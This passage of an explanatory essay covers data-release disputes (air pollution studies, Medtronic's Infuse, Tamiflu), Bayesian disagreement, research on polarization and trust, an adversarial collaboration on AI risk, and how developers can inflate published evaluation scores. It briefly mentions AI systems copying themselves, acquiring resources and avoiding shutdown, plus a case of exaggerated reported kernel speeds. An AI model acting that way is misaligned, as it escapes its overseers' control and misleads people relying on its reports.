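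The original authors called the reanalysis a substantial contribution and said it strengthened their conclusions. But they also thought it had gone too far, and at times seemed like an attempt to "bludgeon the data until they succumbed". If analysts try dozens of extra variables, some will weaken the link by chance. The original authors also noted that the project had cost about a million dollars, and argued that such reviews should be reserved for very serious concerns.

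Later analyses of both groups of people also supported the link. The institute's extended analysis of the Cancer Society's data, published in 2009, confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much higher than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009). But Moolgavkar, who had helped oversee the reanalysis, published further criticisms in 2005 and 2007, as noted in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012), which followed the Six Cities participants until 2009. He questioned the statistical method, whether risk rises in a straight line with pollution, and how much the data could show about air that already met the limits. These criticisms concerned what the results meant, and the team's successful repetition of the original calculations did not answer them.

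### The demand for the raw data

In 1998, Congress passed the Shelby amendment, a law to give the public access to data from federally funded research. It had little effect on these two studies, according to an opinion article in HuffPost. The Cancer Society's study had no federal funding, and Harvard was already publishing most of the non-confidential Six Cities data.

The dispute returned after Republicans won control of the House in 2010. In August 2013, the House science committee issued its first subpoena in 21 years, ordering the EPA to hand over the data behind its air pollution rules. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Committee Republicans Continue Partisan Vendetta Against EPA*, the subpoena covered both studies and all reanalyses of them.

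In *Committee Investigation into EPA's Secret Science*, the majority on the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee complained that only "a select few who support the EPA's agenda" could analyse the data. It argued that taxpayers should be able to check research that justified expensive rules, but did not allege that Krewski's team had made a mistake. Lamar Smith, the committee's chairman, promised to remove personal health information before publishing anything.

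The EPA handed over the data it held, with names and other identifying details removed, but this did not satisfy the committee. The Cancer Society told the EPA that it knew of no way to protect the participants and still let outsiders repeat the study. Analysts repeating it need details that can identify participants, such as where they lived and when they died.

Smith and his colleagues then proposed the Secret Science Reform Act, which would have stopped the EPA from issuing a rule unless the science behind it was public in enough detail for "independent analysis and substantial reproduction". *Secret Science Reform Act of 2014* (2014), the Congressional Record of the debate on 19 November, shows how far apart the parties were. Smith said independent scientists could not verify the benefits the EPA claimed for its rules, and cited a letter from more than 80 scientists and academics who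 thought the bill would not endanger confidentiality. Randy Hultgren, another Republican, compared the EPA's approach to a trial in which only the prosecutor sees the testimony.

Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted a letter in which two health organisations warned that the EPA would have to either ignore good research or break federal law by publishing confidential patient information. She and her colleague Henry Waxman pointed out that other researchers had already confirmed the disputed findings, and Johnson named the Health Effects Institute among them. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Comments on House and Senate Bills* (2014) also warned that the EPA might have to choose between protecting confidentiality and issuing necessary rules.

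Smith had said in his opening speech that the bill did not allow the release of confidential information and instead prevented the EPA from using "unverifiable science". But Johnson was worried about that very restriction. If nobody could publish the Cancer Society's data in a usable form, the EPA could not have based a new rule on that study, no matter how many reviewers had checked it privately.

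The House passed the bill largely along party lines, according to the American Council on Science and Health, which supported it. Versions of the bill passed the House again in 2015 and 2017 but never became law.

The Trump administration then tried to get a similar result through a regulation, which the EPA proposed in April 2018 and published in final form on 6 January 2021, two weeks before President Trump left office. The Week's *Federal judge vacates Trump EPA lame-duck rule limiting scientific studies* reports that the regulation gave less weight to health research whose raw data weren't available. The EPA's leaders said it would increase public confidence, while critics thought the leaders wanted to reduce the influence of the best science.

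The regulation lasted less than four weeks. The EPA had issued it under a law that covers only an agency's internal procedures, but a federal judge in Montana found that it went beyond procedure. E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump’s ‘secret science’ rule* reports that the Biden administration then asked him to annul it, and that he did so on 1 February. The court therefore never decided whether the EPA should use studies with confidential data.

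President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with a government-wide executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information. The order covers only material that an agency possesses and exempts sensitive personal information and confidential business information, so it does not obviously give anyone access to the Harvard or Cancer Society records. But it also directs agencies to consider the transparency of a study's data when deciding how much weight to give it, which could count against a study with confidential records.

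A senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, welcomed the order in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. He argued that it tackles a real problem, the many published findings that other researchers cannot reproduce. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, fearing that political appointees would decide what counts as good science. The order does put a senior appointee in each agency in charge of investigating alleged violations. That appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline.

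In December 2025, the EPA proposed changes to a review of formaldehyde that the previous administration had finished that January. *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* (Zaleski, 2026) reports that the EPA cited the order among its reasons. The agency still considered formaldehyde an unreasonable risk to health but proposed to drop its own scientists' recent estimates of the cancer risk. The reasons Zaleski reports concern the quality and weight of the evidence, not access to raw data.

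### Medtronic's bone protein

In spinal fusion, a surgeon joins two or more bones of the spine, usually with a graft of bone from the patient's hip. A protein that makes bone grow, rhBMP-2, can replace the graft. Medtronic sells it as Infuse. According to BioCentury's *InFuse Bone Graft* (2013), articles in *The Spine Journal* in June 2011 alleged that researchers in Medtronic's trials had failed to report the risks and that the company had not disclosed its financial ties to them. A US Senate committee was also investigating.

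That August, Medtronic agreed to give all its trial data to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project. It also provided $2.5 million for the work with no conditions attached, according to the trade publication Orthopedics This Week. YODA invited applications and chose two teams, one at the University of York in Britain and one at Oregon Health & Science University.

*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) explains how YODA kept the teams apart. Both received the same funding, the same list of questions and individual records for 2,091 patients in 17 trials. Each team wrote its own plan and could not discuss its approach with the other. A YODA coordinator relayed their questions to Medtronic. A Medtronic representative was among those who commented on the drafts, but no reviewer saw both reports before publication. The teams published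 their results on the same day in June 2013.

| Patients given rhBMP-2, compared with those given a graft | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Bones joined after two years | 12% more often | No significant difference for either type of surgery |
| Back pain after two years | Slightly less, but too little to matter to patients | Slightly less after surgery through the abdomen, no significant difference after surgery through the back |
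| Cancer within two years | Not reported | About 3.5 times the risk |
| Cancer within four years | About twice the risk, not significant | About 1.8 times the risk, not significant |

The two teams disagreed about fusion mainly because they had grouped the patients differently. York combined all types of surgery, which gave it 1,078 patients for this question. Oregon analysed two types separately, with 416 and 637 patients. It estimated 5% and 16% more fusion, one figure below York's and the other above, but neither was statistically significant because each group had fewer patients. A surgeon who read only Oregon's report might conclude that the protein had no effect on fusion, although the two sets of estimates are compatible.

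The teams differed on cancer because they chose different time points. Oregon found a significant increase after two years, and York gave no figure for that point. Neither found a significant increase after four years. Few patients in either group developed cancer, and the cancers were of many different kinds, so both teams were cautious about whether the protein had caused them.

The two teams reached similar but not identical conclusions. The Oregon team found it hard to identify any patients who clearly needed the protein. The York team thought that it helped bones to join but did not reduce pain by a worthwhile amount, and that doctors should explain this to patients. Medtech Insight's *No Advantage For Medtronic’s InFuse Versus Bone Graft In Spine Fusion* reports that both teams found that the first published reports had understated the risks. The editor of the journal that published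 the reviews wrote that this agreement between two independent groups should reduce enthusiasm for the product, according to Medical Xpress' *Previous studies overstated evidence on Medtronic spinal fusion product, review finds* (2013).

The reviews did not end the medical argument. Some surgeons still favor using the protein when a graft is likely to fail and failure would be disastrous, and York's result on fusion partly supports them. Low and colleagues, who include members of both teams and the leaders of YODA, could not agree on how much the differences mattered.

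The reviews did change how companies share data. Medtronic was the first drug or device company to let YODA arrange a reanalysis of all its trial data for a product, and YODA then made the data available to other researchers on request. Johnson & Johnson later made its own agreement with Yale.

### Tamiflu

Governments spent heavily on stockpiles of Tamiflu, partly because Roche claimed the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia and kept people out of hospital. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, a team led by Tom Jefferson began updating a review of flu drugs for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The team learned that the claim about complications depended on a summary of ten trials, most of them unpublished.

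Jefferson and his colleagues asked for the full clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that companies prepare for regulators. Roche would not provide them all. The team got some from the European regulator and found that the reports did not always match the published papers and that Roche might have under-reported side effects, according to Medical Xpress (2012). Roche had also admitted to *The BMJ*, a medical journal, that ghostwriters had written some of the papers.

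*The BMJ* supported the campaign and published the correspondence with Roche. Jefferson told MDedge, a medical news site, that neither Roche nor GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug, would have cooperated without the journal. Roche released the full reports in 2013, about four years after the first request.

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It did not significantly reduce hospital admissions, and it made more people feel sick or vomit. Patients who took it reported pneumonia less often, but most trials had not confirmed the diagnosis with an X-ray or another reliable test. The team put the study reports online so anyone could check its work.

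Roche rejected the findings, calling the methods "often unclear and inappropriate" and saying the conclusions could harm public health, according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. Days after the review came out, one of its authors criticised the methods of a study of hospital patients that had credited Tamiflu with saving lives, according to a timeline from Oxford's CEBM.

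Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015), in *Oseltamivir Treatment for Influenza in Adults*, analysed the individual records of 4,328 patients from nine Roche trials. The Cochrane team had not used individual patients' records. Roche had given an unrestricted grant to the foundation that funded the study. Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 18 hours among all the patients, almost the same as in the Cochrane review, and by about 25 hours among those whose tests confirmed flu. In the group with confirmed flu, 0.6% of patients who took Tamiflu went into hospital, compared with 1.7% of those who took a placebo, and fewer had chest infections that needed antibiotics.

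The two reviews therefore agreed about symptoms but not about complications. Part of the disagreement was over which patients to count. There is a good reason to look at confirmed cases, since a flu drug is unlikely to help people who do not have flu. Jefferson's team answered that doctors usually prescribe Tamiflu before they know whether a patient has flu. It also suspected that the drug interferes with the antibodies some tests measure. If so, some treated patients would wrongly count as uninfected, and the comparison of confirmed cases would be unfair.

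Hospital admissions were also rare, so the difference between 0.6% and 1.7% comes from few people. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said earlier researchers with the same dataset had considered most of the trials too small to assess the effect on admissions among high-risk patients. Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University, told the centre the new study was good and careful but left open exactly how and when to use Tamiflu. In 2017, the World Health Organization moved Tamiflu to a lower category on its list of essential medicines.

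### How much each procedure settled

The air pollution review did most to settle whether the original calculations were right. Krewski's team had full access to the data, got almost the same figures as the original authors and had auditors check a sample of the records. The later political argument was about who could see the data and what rules the data could justify. The YODA reviews overturned the favourable conclusions of the early papers, and both teams agreed that patients gained little. After the reports in the Tamiflu dispute were released, the two sides mostly agreed about symptoms but still disagreed strongly about complications.

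The disputes were not equally hard, so the agreed reviewers may not deserve all the credit for this. Tamiflu's trials were too small to show much about hospital admissions, whoever reviewed them. The YODA teams had a similar problem with cancer. The American air pollution data covered hundreds of thousands of people, but even so, Krewski's team could not completely separate the effects of fine particles from those of sulphur dioxide.

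Agreeing on a method can still help, because the parties can argue about it before they know the result. Critics of the air pollution studies could comment on Krewski's plan in advance. Roche and Jefferson's team never agreed on which patients to count, so each could reject the other's choice after seeing the result. YODA let each team choose its own method, and the two reports showed readers how much that choice mattered. Two reviews cost more than one, but a single report would have given readers only one of the two results on fusion.

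The main objection to an agreed reviewer is that people who distrust the data's owner may distrust the reviewer too. The House committee raised this kind of objection when it complained about "a select few". The phrase described the Health Effects Institute's project poorly, since the project had industry money and included published critics among its overseers. But Smith and his colleagues had not taken part in the 1997 agreement, and the people who had could not commit a later Congress to accept the result. Smith's plan would not have solved the problem either. Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* (2013) reports that he intended to give the data to "independent" scientists, and his opponents would have had just as much reason to question his choice.

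After PACE and the climate disputes, a doubter could download the released data and repeat the calculation. After the air pollution review, doubters could read the methods and results in detail, but they could not see the individual records, so they had to trust the reviewers. Krewski's team also had to give up its copies. YODA reduced this problem by letting other researchers apply for the data afterwards. The same question of trust arises with reviewers who work inside AI companies, especially when the company selects them.

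## How people respond to released evidence

Even a complete release settles a dispute only if people change their minds when they see it. We can use probability theory to work out when two reasonable people should end up agreeing. Psychologists have tested how people react to evidence they dislike, and whether openness makes them more trusting.

### When shared data should lead to agreement

Bayes' rule describes how a new result should change someone's opinion of a claim:

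odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance, and odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%.

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who follow this rule and watch the same endless stream of data will eventually make almost the same predictions about the rest of it. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". The exact condition, according to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, is that neither person rules out an event the other considers possible. Someone who gives a claim zero probability will never change their mind, because zero multiplied by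 any ratio is still zero.

QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting heads on 11% of flips and the other on 89%. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip differ by about one percentage point.

Two people predicting coin tosses both know what a head looks like, and heads are all they want to predict. Readers of an AI evaluation usually want to know something other than the score, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and the score is only indirect evidence of that. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) distinguish agreement about future data from agreement about what underlies the data in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. After 10,000 runs, two readers might both be sure that a model will pass 70% of the time and still disagree about whether a pass requires the skill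 the test is supposed to measure.

### When two careful readers move apart

Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability. Ana trusts the test. She thinks a model with the capability would pass 80% of the time and a model without it 20% of the time, so for her a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. Ben suspects the answer key is faulty. He thinks a model with the capability would do the task properly but often be marked wrong, passing only 40% of the time, while a model without it would find a shortcut and pass 50% of the time. For him, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8.

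| Passes seen | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 80% | 44% |
| Two | 94% | 39% |
| Three | 98% | 34% |

Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and every new pass widens the gap. The table assumes the passes are independent. If a single fault affects all three, the later passes are weaker evidence than the first, and Ben should change his view less in response to them.

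More scores will not settle Ana and Ben's disagreement, but transcripts might. If Ben reads them and finds that the model solved the tasks without a shortcut and the answer key was correct, he has reason to adopt Ana's ratio, and three passes would then take him to 98% too. If the transcripts show the model using a shortcut, Ana should move towards Ben's view. A release is more likely to bring people to agreement if it includes evidence on the point they dispute, which here is the quality of the test.

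Ben has serious doubts about the test, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that much smaller doubts can prevent agreement. They consider two people who are each almost certain how the data relate to the truth. Each can be nearly sure of eventually learning the truth and nearly sure that the other will end up with a different opinion. With enough data, chance no longer matters because both know how often each result occurs. But they can still explain that frequency very differently, even if their assumptions are almost identical.

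The economists describe a university president who has to approve a promotion. A colleague tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work, so the candidate's three papers there impress her. Five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she had been told about the journal. Someone who sees an AI model get a near-perfect score on a supposedly very hard test may well doubt that the test is so hard.

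In this theory, whether disagreement lasts depends on how much probability people give to extreme surprises. Agreement survives small doubts if that probability shrinks very fast, as it does under a bell curve, but can fail if it shrinks more slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that when the doubts are small enough, people's opinions stay close for a long time before they separate. Every evaluation produces a finite amount of data, so the period before opinions separate is probably the relevant one for people who broadly agree about how a test works. This doesn't help Ana and Ben, who disagreed about how the test works from the start.

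Evidence can also increase disagreement between people who agree completely about how it arises but disagree about some background fact. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is better.

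Jern and colleagues worked out when the same data can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. This cannot happen if the claim is the only thing that directly affects the data and both people agree on how it does so. It can happen if something else also affects the data, such as who is playing white in a chess game. In their simulations of such cases with randomly chosen probabilities, the two people moved further apart roughly 5% to 12% of the time, so the effect is uncommon but does not require highly unusual assumptions.

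Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, objects that this kind of account leaves out predictable shifts in opinion. People can often predict how an activity will change their views. Someone who joins a campaign group, for example, has a fair idea which way their views will shift. Standard probability theory doesn't allow a rational person to expect such a shift, because their opinion today must equal the average of the opinions they expect to hold later. Dorst argues that predictable shifts can be rational too, but has to abandon part of the standard theory to argue this.

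### How partisans read mixed evidence

In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on how people respond to evidence. They recruited 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The students thought the study supporting their own side was better done and more convincing. After reading both, supporters said they had become more confident that the death penalty deters crime, and opponents said they had become less confident.

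Jern and colleagues show that this result might not be proof of irrational thinking, although many psychologists cited it as such. Suppose a supporter thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty works, but also an 80% chance that most experts believe it doesn't. She suspects that when experts are wrong, their bias affects what their studies find. She will then discount a study showing that the death penalty doesn't work more than one showing that it does. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, reading one study of each kind takes her from 80% to about 88%. An opponent with the reverse opinions goes from 20% to about 12%. Nobody asked the students whether they thought this way, and Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out this reasoning.

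Another weakness of the experiment was that the students reported how much they thought their own views had changed, on a scale from −8 to +8, and people are not very good at judging that. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found polarization when they asked people to report their own change, but not when they compared direct measurements from before and after. Other experiments produced mixed results, according to Jern and colleagues. After reading two conflicting studies on coffee and disease, people who drank no coffee became more worried, while heavy coffee drinkers did not change their minds. Across eight political issues, people with strong opinions tended to move apart and people with weak ones did not.

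Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three much larger experiments, published in 2020, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They randomly assigned people to read different evidence, so they did not have to rely on people's memory of their earlier views. They found no sign that unwelcome evidence backfired. People on both sides generally moved a little toward the view supported by the evidence they read, but if both sides move the same amount in the same direction, the gap between them does not change.

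The finding that people rate evidence more favourably when it suits their side has held up much better than the backfire effect. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives both showed this bias, to almost the same degree. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two American studies with 6,181 participants on whether political ideology predicts how far people adjust their beliefs to evidence. The researchers had disagreed about the answer beforehand, and the links they found were very small.

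Distrust of the source seems to matter more. *Rational Irrationality* tested how people in Australia and the United States responded when told how strongly climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. This information generally raised acceptance of human-caused warming but lowered it among Americans who strongly favoured unregulated markets. In a probability model fitted to the answers, the reversal came from a small group who actively distrusted climate scientists. Someone who thinks scientists coordinate their findings can take strong agreement as evidence of coordination. Similar distrust may have contributed to Anthony Watts's rejection of Berkeley Earth's temperature record.

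Evidence that addresses a person's own reasons for a belief can still weaken that belief substantially. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model that answered their specific arguments. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The later study *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human, which suggests that the model's reputation for neutrality does not explain the effect. By contrast, when evaluators publish a large folder of files, readers have to find the part that answers their doubts themselves.

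### Whether openness makes people more trusting

Many people will never open the released files, but may trust a result more because they know that others can. Tom Rosman and colleagues (2022) tested this in Germany with a survey of 504 people and an experiment with 588. Open materials, data and code increased trust in both studies, although the results of the experiment were less consistent. The researchers also tested whether openness offsets suspicion of privately funded research, and found no evidence that it does. This result is discouraging for AI developers, who have a commercial interest in most of the evaluations they publish.

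Hyunjin Song, David Markowitz and Samuel Taylor (2022) also found that open practices increased trust, among academics as well as the public. Participants judged descriptions of research and did not have to examine any data. Experiments like these measure how much people are reassured by hearing that a study is open, and a careless study with public data could reassure them just as well.

Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich (2020) found that people trusted psychology less after learning how often psychologists had failed to reproduce published findings. The researchers then tried to restore trust by describing new transparency measures, explaining the failures, or saying that more findings could now be reproduced. None of these had a statistically significant effect, though the samples were too small to rule out modest benefits. Trust may therefore be easier to lose than to recover,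 and a developer that releases its files only after an error becomes public may gain little trust by doing so.

In experiments with more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave some participants a vague, reassuring message about a Covid-19 vaccine and others a frank description of its good or bad features. People who learned about the bad features were less willing to take the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more and were less inclined to believe conspiracy theories than those who read the vague message. The vague message did not make people more willing to be vaccinated. By analogy, an AI developer that publishes an unfavourable result might lose some customers but gain credibility. But the participants read only one message, and AI companies start with a different reputation from health authorities.

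The amount of detail matters too. René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course where students graded each other's essays and a program adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless it explained how the adjustment worked. When it also showed them the raw grades and the calculation, their trust fell again. The study was small, but it suggests that disappointed people may use extra detail to find new grounds for complaint, some of which may be justified.

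In a 2023 experiment, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about labels certifying that an auditor had found an AI system trustworthy. The labels increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially for high-stakes uses such as medical decisions. But labels work on people who can't judge the audit behind them, so a label based on a worthless audit might have had much the same effect.

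### O'Neill's objection to transparency

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that we should aim to trust people who deserve it and distrust people who don't, rather than simply to trust more. By that standard, an experiment showing that openness increases trust is incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

O'Neill also doubted that transparency does much to build trust of any kind. She argued that deception damages trust far more than secrecy does, and transparency removes only secrecy, so an institution can publish a great deal and still mislead people. People who know that everything they write will become public may also write less frankly, which is a concern for review reports. Publishing many documents can leave readers more confused if they cannot tell which ones are reliable. Readers need to be able to question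 and check a source before they can decide whether to trust it.

O'Neill's critics can reply that deception is harder when others can inspect the records. Once people could run Sakana's kernels, they soon discovered that its reported speeds were exaggerated. Critics can also point out that most readers don't need to check the records themselves, as long as a few competent people do and would speak up about a problem. That is true, but most readers then have to decide which experts to believe, and AI experts often disagree in public.

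O'Neill is better understood as arguing for a particular kind of openness than for secrecy. She was a member of the group behind the Royal Society's 2012 report *Science as an Open Enterprise*, which said that data should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. A folder of unlabelled transcripts is accessible, but it might not be intelligible, assessable or usable.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

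People may fail to agree because they never engage properly with each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to fix that. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The institute had already held a forecasting tournament in 2022, in which specialists in various threats to humanity argued with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't put in enough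 effort or hadn't understood the case for AI risk.

The institute therefore recruited 22 people for a more intensive exchange in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about it, and most were recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by the effective altruism community. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

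Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed a good deal to these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

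Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main reason the two sides disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. They also agreed on some important questions. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When the institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

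They disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in general outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

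The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would evaluate an AI and find that it could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said a real demonstration would affect them more than theory had. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without one. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5%.

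That average covers both possible answers, and a surprising answer could have a much larger effect. Probability theory also limits how much a confident sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood, would then exceed 0.1%. Another difficulty, similar to the dispute between Ana and Ben, is that people may picture different events when they hear the same news. Told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person might picture a dangerous system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that only technically met the definition.

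The exchange involved only 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, so the result may not apply to readers with milder views. Anyone can examine how the participants' estimates changed, because the Forecasting Research Institute released the anonymised data and code.

Both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the AI test results that occurred. These errors need not bring the groups closer to agreement on the risk of catastrophe,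 because Rosenberg and colleagues had found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux. Someone could badly underestimate that progress and still have little reason to change their estimate of the risk.

Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Few had abandoned their original theory, but several had learned under what conditions each side's theory held. These scholars were mostly arguing about experiments they could run together within a few years, and such disputes are easier to settle than disagreements about what will have happened to humanity by 2100.

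### Sarewitz on science and conflicts of values

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that more evidence can prolong a dispute that stems from conflicting values. Nature is complicated enough that each side can find sound research to support its position. In disputes over genetically modified crops, ecologists tend to study how altered genes might spread and disturb other species, while plant geneticists know more about the alteration itself. Both may be right about what they study, but a country can't determine from either kind of knowledge how much risk to accept in return for better harvests. More research gives both sides more evidence to cite and lets politicians put off the decision. Sarewitz therefore wanted people to argue openly about their values first, then use science to pursue the goals they had chosen.

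The same could easily happen with AI evaluations. A cybersecurity test might show that a model is very good at finding software flaws. People who want to restrict such models would cite the danger of attacks, and people who want to release them would cite the benefit to defenders, even if both groups accepted all the data. The many-analyst studies also suggest that analysts can get results supporting both sides from a single dataset if the question is loosely defined.

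Critics argue instead that some disputes last because of deliberate campaigns to spread doubt. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how tobacco companies and opponents of environmental regulation kept promoting uncertainty after scientists had largely settled the facts. If such campaigns are the main cause, the remedy is to expose them, and relying less on evidence would only help the people who run them. The two explanations are compatible, because a campaign to spread doubt works best when the people running it can use some real findings to support it.

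Evidence has also sometimes changed policy quickly. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Sarewitz attributed that success partly to the availability of substitutes, which made the decision less costly for industry. The same evidence might have had much less influence if limiting the chemicals had meant giving up refrigerators.

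Sarewitz's argument applies best to disputes about decisions. It gives no reason to leave a wrong number uncorrected, and correcting the number can at least stop people from basing their case on it. A developer could misuse the argument by describing every criticism of its results as a difference in values. The easiest way to test such a claim is to let the critics look at the data.

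## What happens when the developer controls the release

A developer can mislead people without publishing any false figures. It can run many tests and report only the best result, or say nothing about the tests that went badly. If it also decides which files outsiders see, they may confirm every published figure and never learn about the unreported results. Doctors were in that position with Tamiflu while most of its trials were unpublished.

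### The best of 27 scores

Suppose a developer trains 27 variants of a model, each of which would pass 70% of a certain kind of task in the long run, and tests each variant on 500 tasks. Chance typically moves a score about two percentage points (one standard error) above or below 70%. The best of 27 such scores is on average about two standard errors too high, so if the developer publishes only the best score, it will typically be about 74%.

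The usual margin of error doesn't account for a developer choosing which score to publish. A 95% confidence interval misses the true value about one time in 20 for a single score, but about half the time for the best of 27 scores, because the developer has picked the luckiest result.

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of variants. The best of two scores is on average about 0.6 standard errors too high, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of 100 about 2.5. These figures assume the variants' errors are unrelated. If all the variants attempt the same tasks, they tend to fail the same ones, so the exaggeration is usually smaller.

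Publishing the per-run data for the winning variant would not expose the problem. The 500 rows would show a 74% pass rate, and every pass would be real. Readers would need to know how many variants the developer had tested, and preferably all 27 scores. Testing the winning variant on 500 new tasks could also expose the problem, because it would probably score about 70%.

In practice, variants are seldom equally good, so the top score usually reflects some real quality as well as luck, and only the luck disappears in a second test. Choosing the best variant is sensible as long as the developer then releases it.

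### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people can sometimes work out what a silent seller is hiding. Suppose that AI models have quality scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Each developer knows its model's score and can either publish it truthfully or say nothing. If nobody published, readers would assume that every model scored 50, the average. Developers with higher scores would therefore publish them. Readers would then know that the silent models scored below 50, or 25 on average, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developers of the worst models have any reason to stay silent.

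Publishing usually costs something, such as staff time or help to competitors. Suppose the cost is worth 10 points to the developer. It will publish only if its score, minus 10, is higher than the score readers would otherwise assume. Let t be the score at which the developer doesn't mind either way. Silent models have scores between 0 and t, so readers assume t/2:

t − 10 = t / 2, which gives t = 20

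Developers with scores below 20 stay silent, and readers assume that their models score 10. Silence here clearly means a low score, but readers cannot tell whether that score is 2 or 19.

Silence is much weaker evidence of a bad score if readers don't know whether the developer ran the test, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose publishing is free, but there is a 50% chance that a developer has no score to publish. Developers with scores below about 41 can then stay silent, and readers will assume a score of about 41. Untested models average 50 and models with hidden scores average about 21, but there are more untested models, so the average for the whole silent group is about 41.

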